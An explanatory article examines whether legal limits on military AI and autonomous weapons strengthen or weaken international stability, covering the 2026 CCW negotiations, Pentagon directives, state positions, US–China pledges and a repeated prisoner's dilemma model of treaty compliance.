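# Do legal limits on military AI weaken or strengthen international stability and arms control?

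## What counts as a legal limit on military AI, and what counts as stability?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks people once thought needed human intelligence, such as recognising a tank in a video feed or ranking targets for a strike. Legal limits restrict which of these systems states may build or keep, and how they may use them. Supporters of new rules expect them to keep people in control of the use of force and make accidental wars less likely. Sceptics expect careful states to restrict themselves while rivals cheat. People have long had the same disagreement about arms control, in which states agree to limit the weapons they have, deploy or use.

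Much of the current debate takes place within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. A News reported that the treaty's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave government experts two more years to work on an instrument for autonomous weapons but did not settle whether it will be legally binding.

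### Autonomous weapons and decision-support software

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, use nearly the same definition. A drone with no pilot on board does not qualify if a person at a screen still chooses every target. An autonomous weapon also need not use AI. Israel's Harpy, designed several decades ago, circles over an area until its sensor detects an enemy radar, then dives onto it without anyone approving that particular target. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, quoted a Pentagon official who expected more such weapons to use AI, but not all of them. Among newer designs, Russia's V2U drone comes closest to full autonomy, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026),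 a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, though no army has yet fielded a machine that can plan and carry out an entire attack when given only a goal.

An AI decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action to the people who make the decisions. One example is the Maven Smart System, intelligence and targeting software that the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), Israel says its own tools work similarly, with software helping analysts cross-reference information, officers approving the targets, and commanders deciding whether to strike.

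That approval is a weaker check when the person giving it defers to the software. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) cites experiments in which people monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. They did worse than people who had no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when their training and other instruments contradicted it. Psychologists call this automation bias. An officer with this bias formally makes the decision, but the software has in effect picked the target. The CSIS analysts therefore want the Pentagon to treat targeting software as a weapon system once it can select and engage targets without an operator. A limit that covered only drones and missiles would miss the software, where they say lethal decisions are increasingly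 made.

Some drones are steered by a person until jamming cuts the radio link, then finish the attack alone. Most current drones need a continuous link, so armies have a strong reason to build this kind. How to classify such a drone depends on what the operator did before the link failed. If the operator had already locked it onto a particular truck, the drone is only following a target that a person chose. Ukraine's defence ministry says the country's newest interceptor drones work this way: an operator picks the incoming aircraft and orders the attack, and the interceptor then guides itself. If the link fails while the drone is still approaching, and it then searches for anything that resembles a truck, the machine is choosing the target.

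A Russian drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians, may belong to the second sort. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Outlook India, operators steered the drone towards the station, and onboard software apparently chose the exact object to hit, probably propane tanks. The evidence comes from recovered wreckage and from Ukrainian officials and specialists. Russia has not publicly confirmed this account.

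For years diplomats had no common wording for such cases, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* noted. The CCW experts agreed on a working characterization in September 2026. Just before they adopted it, their chair put two understandings on record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The first is that the characterization depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever purpose its designers had. The second is that a group of targets determined by personnel differs from a category within which the system decides which objects to attack. The drone locked onto a truck thus appears to fall outside the characterization, and the searching drone inside it. It is less clear how the characterization applies to a drone that can do both but was locked onto a truck when it was used.

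### What a limit can forbid

A rule can apply at any point between the first design of a weapon and the last seconds of an attack.

| The limit forbids | A state may still | A breach would be |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the weapon | Study the idea and prepare defences | A design or test programme |
| Possessing it | Experiment, short of a stockpile | A stock of finished weapons |
| Deploying it | Keep it in storage | A unit that holds it in the field |
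| Using it | Build it and threaten with it | An attack |
| Using it against people | Attack tanks, ships or radars | An attack that seeks out human beings |
| Using it without human control | Use it under supervision | An attack that nobody supervised |

Limits near the bottom of the table leave a state with more capability, and whether it has breached them depends on what happened inside a command post, which satellites cannot observe. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them in a semi-autonomous role. The same weapon can therefore comply with or violate a rule about use, depending on its setting and the orders given.

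Real proposals combine several kinds of limit. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025 from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), would bar states from using such a weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects. It would also have them refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, apart from the few they need for training and countermeasures. For all the rest, it relies on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which commanders would secure partly by restricting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.

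Much of this restates duties that states already have, and a government that believes its weapons are lawful would give up little by accepting it. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposed rules that would take away options armies have today. The rules would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and confine other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Those other weapons could attack a tank, for example, but not a house that soldiers have occupied, although existing law may allow an attack on the house.

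### The legal form of a limit

A treaty binds only the states that join it. Under the CCW's consensus rule, a single party can block a new protocol.

The existing law of war, or international humanitarian law, governs conduct in war whatever the technology. Its central duties are to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive (proportionality), and to take feasible precautions. States do not all have exactly the same duties. Turkey's delegate reminded the experts in September that Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of these rules in detail. The delegate added that Turkey would read "must" in the experts' text as referring to obligations that each state already had.

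National law and directives bind a state's own forces. The best-known example is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force and sets out reviews for weapons that might attack the wrong thing. A government can rewrite its own directive quickly. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update this one, and Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter what would protect American troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding or shortened testing. A Senate panel has also approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). If they became law, the Pentagon could not undo them alone.

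A political commitment is a public pledge that is not legally binding. Sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Horowitz classes the declaration as a confidence-building measure, a Cold War tool for rivals who share an interest in avoiding accidental war. A limit's legal status is a poor guide to how demanding it is. The Biden–Xi pledge covers a graver decision than anything in the experts' draft, yet it is not legally binding.

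The experts left the form of their text open. They adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026 as elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as their chair later told a meeting (United Nations, 2026).

### Three kinds of stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which no side feels pressure to strike first, so war comes only by deliberate choice. Horowitz traces the idea to essays on nuclear strategy that Albert Wohlstetter and Thomas Schelling wrote in the late 1950s. Wohlstetter argued that deterrence depends on forces that can survive a surprise attack and retaliate, which strategists call a second-strike capability. A country confident in this capability can wait in a crisis. Schelling asked how agreements between enemies might reduce the advantage of surprise. Later writers, including Elbridge Colby and James Acton, have disputed how broadly to define the concept,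 and Horowitz grants that it is clearer in the abstract than in particular cases. Strategic stability does not prevent a war that a government has decided to fight, so a limit on AI could improve stability without stopping a planned invasion.

Strategists commonly distinguish two kinds of stability. Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first during a confrontation. Arms-race stability is the absence of pressure to build more weapons because a rival might do so.

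A single measure can improve arms race stability while weakening crisis stability. Suppose a small nuclear power has 40 missiles and its rival could destroy 90% of them in a surprise attack, leaving four. The small power wants 200 missiles so that 20 would survive, but its rival would probably build more in response. A treaty that limits the small power to 40 missiles prevents that race. In a confrontation, however, knowing that only four missiles would survive gives its leaders a reason to fire early or to hand warning and launch to software that reacts faster than people do. Horowitz similarly suggests that larger arsenals might reduce the need for dangerous uses of AI, and that states that doubt their second-strike capability, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may find automation more tempting.

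### Compliance and effect

A state complies with a rule when its conduct matches the rule, whether or not the rule caused that conduct. The rule's effect is the difference between what the state does and what it would have done without the rule. For example, in 2016 the head of the US Air Force's Global Strike Command said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, above all for nuclear missions. If a treaty had banned uncrewed nuclear bombers that year, the United States would have complied fully, but the treaty would have had almost no effect on it. The same treaty might have had an effect on Russia, where official sources had speculated about an uncrewed bomber after 2040.

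A rule can also restrain a state that breaks it. If a state would have used a forbidden weapon in 1,000 attacks without the rule, but uses it in 50, the rule has prevented 950 such attacks despite being broken 50 times.

Advocates often treat compliance with a limit as proof that the limit had an effect. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) credits a CCW protocol with stopping blinding lasers before their use became widespread. That is good evidence of compliance, but showing that the protocol had an effect would also require signs that armies wanted these lasers and would otherwise have fielded them. Vague wording makes the problem worse because almost any conduct can comply with a vague rule. Turkey, for example, does not think that the experts' references to human control require constant direct control over a weapon.

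### Four claims inside the dispute

Debates about limits and stability usually involve several claims. A person can accept any one of the four below and reject the rest, and different evidence bears on each.

Sceptics of treaties often argue that limits do not bind strong states, which sign treaties that suit them and leave when the rules become inconvenient. Wartime breaches by powerful parties would support this view, as would statistical studies showing that parties to a treaty behave like similar states that did not join. The best evidence against it would be internal records showing that a strong state gave up a weapon it wanted and could build, partly because of the law. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement in Geneva. This counts slightly against the sceptics, since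 a government that expected to ignore a treaty would have little reason to resist it. But a government might also resist because it feared the embarrassment of breaking the treaty, or because it expected to be the only one that obeyed.

That last fear leads to a different complaint, that limits handicap those who obey them. It assumes asymmetric compliance, in which one party keeps a limit and its rival does not. The CSIS paper makes the case by describing Russia as developing its V2U drone free of the ethical and regulatory limits that the West observes. Anyone who argues both that limits don't bind strong states and that they cripple the United States has to explain why they bind the United States. Evidence for the complaint would be battles or campaigns that the obedient side lost because it lacked the forbidden weapon. The complaint would fail if other weapons did the job nearly as well,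 or if the rule also protected the side that kept it. Horowitz recalls that in 2003 misplaced trust in the Patriot missile system's identification of friend and foe led to deaths by friendly fire, and a rule that requires testing and human judgement guards against such errors. The CSIS paper also blames America's lag in battlefield software on fragmented, top-down procurement, which is not a legal constraint.

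States usually deal with a cheating rival through reciprocity, keeping a rule only if the other side does. Reciprocity requires verification, meaning ways to check each other's compliance, and enough time to respond to breakout, a fast move from compliance to a militarily useful forbidden capability. If a weapon can already select targets and only policy prevents it from doing so, breakout could take only as long as giving an order.

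Supporters of new rules claim that limits make crises safer, chiefly because machines may act on errors or too fast for leaders to think. Direct evidence is missing because, as Horowitz stresses, armies have barely begun to bring modern AI into nuclear systems. The claim therefore has to be tested against older false alarms, incidents with uncrewed systems and war games. It is stronger where a person stopped a machine's mistake from spreading, as in 1983, when a Soviet officer correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be a malfunction. Cases where the banned software would have given leaders more warning, or made a second strike more certain, count against it.

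The remaining claim is that broken limits damage arms control as a whole, so a bad treaty is worse than none. If this is true, we should see states leave or refuse unrelated agreements after a violation and give the violation as their reason. If violations instead lead to repairs, or the parties keep honouring their other agreements, the claim is too strong. Cause is hard to establish because two governments whose relations are collapsing may cheat on one treaty and abandon another for the same underlying reason. The second treaty might then have ended even if nobody had broken the first.

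## What legal limits exist now, and which states want more?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons or targeting software. The law of war still covers both, and in September 2026 experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, including Russians and Americans, affirmed that it applies to autonomous weapons. Governments disagree about whether existing law is enough.

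### Rules already in force

The law of war places duties on people. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon must judge beforehand whether the attack will respect the rules that protect civilians, and is responsible for the result. Nobody can hold a machine accountable for a violation, as Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, said in Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots*.

That judgement is harder for an autonomous weapon than for an ordinary missile. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the person who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. Suppose a commander sends one to spend two hours searching a district for artillery. The commander must be satisfied that an attack would be lawful anywhere in the district at any point in those two hours, including when a school lets out. Existing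 law sets no numerical limit on the size of the district or the length of the search.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires a party that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own review and need not publish it. The United States, Israel and India have not joined the protocol, although the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy.

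Software updates make the duty to review weapons harder to apply. A drone may pass its review in January and receive a new target-recognition model in March, and governments have not agreed when such a change requires a new review. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the French and American delegates both listed the review of modified systems as unfinished work, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

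The 2023 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires a weapon's controls to make clear to trained operators which actions they perform and which the system performs. Operators must also have feedback on the system's status and a clear procedure for switching its functions on and off. Anyone who authorises or directs the use of such a weapon must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

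That text may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* orders a review of the directive every year, in addition to the 90-day update. The update was due on 3 September, but no new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post report.

The Pentagon does not publish all of its rules, however. In April 2026 it approved a new targeting doctrine without releasing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried the story as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the doctrine, humans currently initiate actions, but AI is expected to initiate them in future while humans monitor. The doctrine also states that the speed of future wars and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official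 replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which can be true now even if the doctrine's forecast is right.

In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the requirement of positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy and creates no penalty. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two broader bills meant to preserve human accountability and skills as the armed forces adopt AI. Neither had passed when Frudd (2026) wrote about them in *Bessent* in November.

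### The experts' report of September 2026

The consensus rule has shaped the CCW talks for years. By the previous review conference, in December 2021, 40 countries had called for new international law on autonomous weapons, but the conference could not agree to negotiate it. *Killer Robots* (2021), by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, attributes this failure mainly to Russia, the United States, India and Israel. The United States had suggested two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, but this won little support. The parties settled on ten days of meetings in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures.

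In 2023 they gave the experts the more specific task of formulating the elements of an instrument, while leaving its legal form open. The experts met for 30 days over three years and worked through a draft that their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The report they adopted on 4 September 2026 contains the working characterization of autonomous weapons and a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law. It also lists measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

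American and Russian diplomats removed a series of safeguards from the draft in about 15 hours on the last day, three people familiar with the closed talks told the Washington Post. According to Fakti's summary of the report, *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, the deleted passages would have required autonomous weapons to work predictably and reliably, and states to consider ethics. Another deleted passage would have had a person check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. RTVI adds that the UN's cameras were off and civil society observers had to leave the room. Russia and the United States each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other countries, and proposed amendments too fast for small delegations to keep up. The State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not answer the Post's questions.

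Delegates confirmed much of this anonymously sourced account on the record the following week. Brazil's delegate said that every earlier version had contained the language on reliability, predictability and traceability. Cuba and Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations. Austria complained that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The United States praised the report as a tremendous accomplishment, above all for its paragraphs on control and human judgement.

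Brazil also objected that the final text does not recognise a prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, which the December 2025 draft had barred states from using. Brazil regards this prohibition as part of existing law. If that is right, the experts could not agree even to write down an obligation that states already have. Otherwise, the draft would have created a new duty presented as existing law, which opponents of new rules say they want to avoid. A promise merely to "codify" existing law therefore does not settle much, because states disagree about what that law contains.

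### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. Committee resolutions are not binding. Support for a treaty is also narrower than the vote suggests, since an instrument could consist of voluntary guidelines. Around 100 countries backed binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters.

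Before the review conference opened on 16 November, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair its committee on new weapons, proposed 15 days of treaty negotiation in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a faster schedule of 25 days and a draft in 2027.

Russia held up the opening day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines. Diplomats negotiated the next mandate in private, but Løvold (2026) reconstructed the successive drafts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Diplomats put square brackets around disputed wording.

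| Time | Wording under discussion | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Most states supported this |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" and "protocol" in brackets | Rival wording: "consider and formulate", and "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | It would mainly specify and codify existing law |
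| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts | Drafters first presumed that the instrument would be a protocol, then dropped the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" | The legal form was now open |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone |

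Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International and openly favours a treaty, so his conclusion that states must now go elsewhere is an advocate's. Some of his account relies on informal remarks by delegates, including a report that Russia's head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. The beginning and end of his chronology match the account on Alabama Public Radio, whose reporter saw the negotiators emerge at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

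For supporters of a treaty, losing the word "protocol" was a greater defeat than the change of verb. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee finished one in 2024. But that committee's mandate specified a convention, while the CCW's experts have to write an "instrument" and could satisfy their mandate with a non-binding document.

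During their two-year mandate, the experts can also recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether to make it a binding protocol, Anews reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. A binding protocol would still need consensus, so the states that resisted one in November can do so again in 2028. Nakamitsu also regretted that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how parties carry out the existing convention.

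### What governments say they want

Russia made the plainest case against new rules at the September meeting. Its delegate argued that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, and that nobody has offered a convincing reason for additional preventive restrictions. The delegate also saw "big advantages" in autonomous weapons, arguing that they could reduce the kind of harm the law of war exists to prevent. Russia accepts that people must exercise control over these weapons but wants each state to choose the form and method. It hopes the experts' group will remain a forum for discussion, and considers talks outside the CCW counterproductive.

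The United States likewise prefers discussion. In September its delegate asked for more annual sessions, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and further explanation of how existing rules apply, but not for treaty negotiations. The delegate also proposed that states voluntarily tell one another how they carry out their legal duties, calling this a confidence-building measure.

American opposition to international rules on AI has hardened since 2024. That year only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and the United States supported another on military AI. In 2025 the United States voted against a similar resolution on military AI, arguing that it could lead to global governance, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported. On 22 September 2026 Trump told the General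 Assembly that his country rejected any globalist scheme for controlling AI. But the American preference for voluntary rules on autonomous weapons is older than his current administration, since Biden's government proposed a code of conduct in 2021.

Israel voted against the October resolution and opposed a quick move to binding rules in November, though its reasons are less clear from its votes. It had also been among the states that stopped negotiations in 2021.

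India's delegate argued in September that states "inhabit different security realities" and that rules should not impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technology. India wants to give the experts time to keep deliberating and to compare how governments apply the agreed principles at home. Like Russia, it opposes a parallel set of rules negotiated elsewhere.

China took a less definite position. In September its delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and expected "consensus-based negotiations" at the review conference, but those negotiations were to produce a mandate for the next stage of work, which need not be a treaty. In 2021 Human Rights Watch had counted China among the countries calling for new law, but only for a ban on use, which would still let China build and stockpile the weapons. China was not among the five states that voted against the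 October resolution.

In February 2026, Ukraine and several European governments signed a declaration of voluntary principles on responsible military AI. The declaration did not require Ukraine to give up any weapons, and signing it does not show whether Ukraine would accept a binding ban while Russia refuses one.

The seven treaty countries accept, as Russia does, that existing law applies, but they don't trust each government to work out the details alone. Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. New Zealand wanted a binding instrument because it would set common standards and last. Mexico said the legal response had to keep up with fast-moving technology. Brazil would not accept another round of deliberation and asked for a new protocol. Panama suggested that if the mandate stayed much the same, the experts should meet for no more than five days. It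 also proposed exploring Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol. In October Belgium warned that failure would damage confidence in the convention.

The ICRC accepts these legal arguments and adds a moral one. Its lawyers doubt that commanders can apply the law of war to a weapon whose effects they can't predict or limit. A sufficiently reliable weapon might overcome that objection. But the ICRC also thinks it is wrong for an algorithm to determine whether a person lives or dies, and Hinds says no improvement in technology can fix that. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would therefore apply however accurate they became.

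The ICRC asked for binding rules within a year, with the support of the UN secretary-general and Pope Leo. Alabama Public Radio linked the urgency to Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, and cited a UN figure that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. It also reported that people still control these drones remotely. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would therefore prevent few of those deaths today.

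Accounts conflict on where France and Germany stood, and their September statements help to explain why. France said the next mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations" but that it would work towards whatever commanded consensus. Germany spoke of deepening work on "a meaningful instrument" without calling for negotiations or a binding text. The two countries had also joined Belgium and Singapore in a paper setting out several options. On this evidence, France was open to a treaty mandate but did not insist on one, and Germany had not committed itself. It is unclear what either country argued in the closed sessions in November.

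Singapore's delegate said that many people would see a binding instrument as the gold standard, but that it would hardly be effective without the states that have significant autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, however, had responded to the 2021 deadlock by recommending an independent process in which no single state could veto the text, like those that produced the treaties on antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because separate forums might deepen the divisions. Each of these views depends partly on whether a treaty can influence states that refuse to join it.

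### Pledges without legal force

Governments, including some that resist a treaty, have also made political commitments. Countries that endorse the 2023 Political Declaration pledge to use military AI consistently with international law, test it, train its operators, and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. US interest in the declaration seems to have faded. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* refers to capacity-building work "previously done" under the declaration and suggests that a separate series of summits could absorb some of it.

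The United States and China both endorsed the call to action from the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, but China declined to endorse the text of the second in 2024. The third summit, postponed from September 2025, took place in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. The signatories included Canada, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, judges that both powers are abandoning efforts to prevent the worst outcomes of AI warfare.

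The United States and China nevertheless agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, must make decisions about nuclear weapons. The White House announced the pledge and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Neither government said whether it would lead to further talks.

Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Geneva conference. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it on CNBC the next day, using "SI", for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. Reports by Reuters in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* and by Bloomberg in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* both rely on that interview for the substance of the deal. Trump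 spoke more loosely of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

Bessent worded the understanding in three ways, each of which would restrict different things. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Read literally, this would cover a drone choosing between two trucks. He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which would allow autonomous AI in smaller attacks. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That wording would be satisfied if a general ordered an offensive, even if autonomous drones picked every target.

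The understanding also lacks a shared definition of "major" and of what it means for a human to be "involved", so Washington and Beijing could each claim to be honouring it while their forces behaved quite differently. Trump, Xi and Putin issued a declaration the same day reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). That older statement concerns nuclear war in general and does not settle what software may do.

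Seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Under the narrowest of Bessent's three versions, the command could keep all its weapons as long as a person ordered each major operation.

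## Why would a state keep a rule that costs it a military advantage?

Nobody can force the United States or China to honour what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen. A binding treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same weakness, because there is no world government to enforce it. States still keep many rules that nobody enforces. Scholars disagree about why, and so about what a limit on military AI could achieve.

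### When law follows interest

In *A Theory of Customary International Law*, the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argue that states follow customary law out of self-interest. Customary law consists of practices that states follow in the belief that the law requires them. Goldsmith and Posner examined the rules on neutrality, diplomatic immunity, maritime jurisdiction and the capture of ships in wartime, and concluded that most merely reflected a coincidence of interests, with each state doing what suited it anyway. They explained the rest as coercion by a strong state, or as bargains between two states in which each complied so that the other would. Their wider theory also allows for coordination, where every state gains from having a common rule and none gains from breaking it.

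On this view, a country with no autonomous weapons programme would give up nothing by complying with a ban, so its compliance would not show that the ban had influenced it. The Biden–Xi pledge on nuclear weapons could also be a coincidence of interests, if neither leader wanted software to start a nuclear war. Goldsmith and Posner also doubt that large groups of states cooperate to keep customs that require each of them to give something up. A rule among the CCW's 128 parties would therefore depend on many separate relationships, such as those between the United States and China or Russia and Ukraine.

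Critics reply that Goldsmith and Posner separate law from self-interest too sharply. A rule can change what serves a state's interests. If allies would stop sharing intelligence with a state whose army broke a ban, the ban gives that state a self-interested reason to comply.

*A Theory of the Laws of War* (Posner 2002) also explains why states might want such a rule and still fail to agree on one. In its model, nations fight more readily when weapons are effective and less readily when weapons are destructive, so they should want laws that limit effective weapons but permit destructive ones. An autonomous weapon that hits its targets with little other damage would be a good candidate for a limit, although Russia presents the same quality as a reason to allow it. But nations have different resources, so any limit disadvantages some more than others, and those that expect to lead in the forbidden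 weapon have reason to refuse.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists use a model called the prisoner's dilemma to study agreements that require rivals to give something up. Suppose two rivals have agreed not to field autonomous weapons that target people. In each period, such as a year, each state either complies or secretly cheats. Four payoffs describe how well a state does in one period.

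| Symbol | What happens | Payoff in the example |
|---|---|---|
| T | The state cheats while its rival complies | 5 |
| R | Both comply | 3 |
| P | Both arm | 1 |
| S | The state complies while its rival cheats | 0 |

If the game lasts only one period, arming is the better choice whatever the rival does. It brings a payoff of 5 instead of 3 if the rival complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival cheats. Both states therefore arm and get 1, although each would get 3 if both complied.

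Repetition can change this, because a state that cheats now may be worse off later. The weight a state gives the next period, d, lies between 0 and 1. With d = 0.9, a payoff next year counts for 0.9 of the same payoff this year, and a payoff in two years counts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of it. A government may give the future less weight because it is impatient or doubts that the relationship will last. The detection lag, L, is the number of periods in which a cheating state has an advantage before its rival finds out and arms too. The model assumes that the rival then stays armed forever.

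A state that always complies gets R in every period, and the weighted sum is

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

A state that cheats gets T for L periods and P in every period after that. Its weighted sum is

T(1 − d^L) / (1 − d) + d^L × P / (1 − d).

Complying is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives

R ≥ T(1 − d^L) + d^L × P,

and rearranging gives

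d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

On the right, T − R is what a cheat gains in each period before discovery, and T − P is how far its payoff falls once the rival has armed. In the example, the right side is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. Since 0.9 to the sixth power is about 0.53 and to the seventh about 0.48, restraint holds with a lag of six periods but not seven. The totals agree. A state that always complies gets 3 / 0.1 = 30, while one that cheats gets about 28.7 with a lag of six periods and 30.9 with a lag of seven.

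| Periods before the rival responds | Total payoff from cheating | Does cheating beat 30? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | No |
| 3 | 20.8 | No |
| 6 | 28.7 | No |
| 7 | 30.9 | Yes |
| 10 | 36.1 | Yes |

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derived an equivalent condition for a game in continuous time. His lag runs until the rival can respond, so it includes the time needed to field a response as well as the time needed to detect cheating. If an army discovers cheating after two years and needs five more to field a matching weapon, the lag is seven years, which is too long for the agreement in the example.

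The result also depends on how long each government expects peace to last, so limits are weakest between the rivals most likely to fight. If a government sees a 40% chance each year that war will end the arrangement, and is otherwise patient, d falls to 0.6 and the agreement survives only if the lag is no longer than one year.

S does not appear in the condition, which covers only the temptation to cheat, but it affects the state that is cheated. If the rival cheats and the lag is six periods, the state that complied gets nothing for six periods and 1 per period afterwards, worth about 5.3 in total. It would have had 10 if both sides had armed from the start. This loss is what sceptics fear from asymmetric compliance, and a government that fears it may refuse to sign even when its rival would have complied.

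### What the model leaves out

The calculation leaves out several things that matter for autonomous weapons:

- States have to choose a rule before they can keep it. Fearon shows that caring about the future, which helps an agreement survive, also gives each side a reason to hold out for better terms.
- Rivals rarely gain equally. If mutual restraint is worth 4 to one state and only 2 to the other, the less satisfied state needs d^L to be at least 0.75, and the agreement survives a lag of only two periods.
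- Cheating can shift the balance of power. Fearon notes that the threat to retaliate loses its force if the cheat has meanwhile become too strong to punish, as it might after winning a campaign with forbidden drones.
- More than two countries build these weapons. In *Multilateral Arms Races*, Zagare shows that even a third state makes restraint much harder, though it can still be rational for everyone to pause if some of the states form a coalition that benefits from pausing.
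- Governments may find a violation and do nothing. They may lack proof they can publish, or have other business with the violator.
- Innocent conduct can look like cheating, especially when the difference lies in software.
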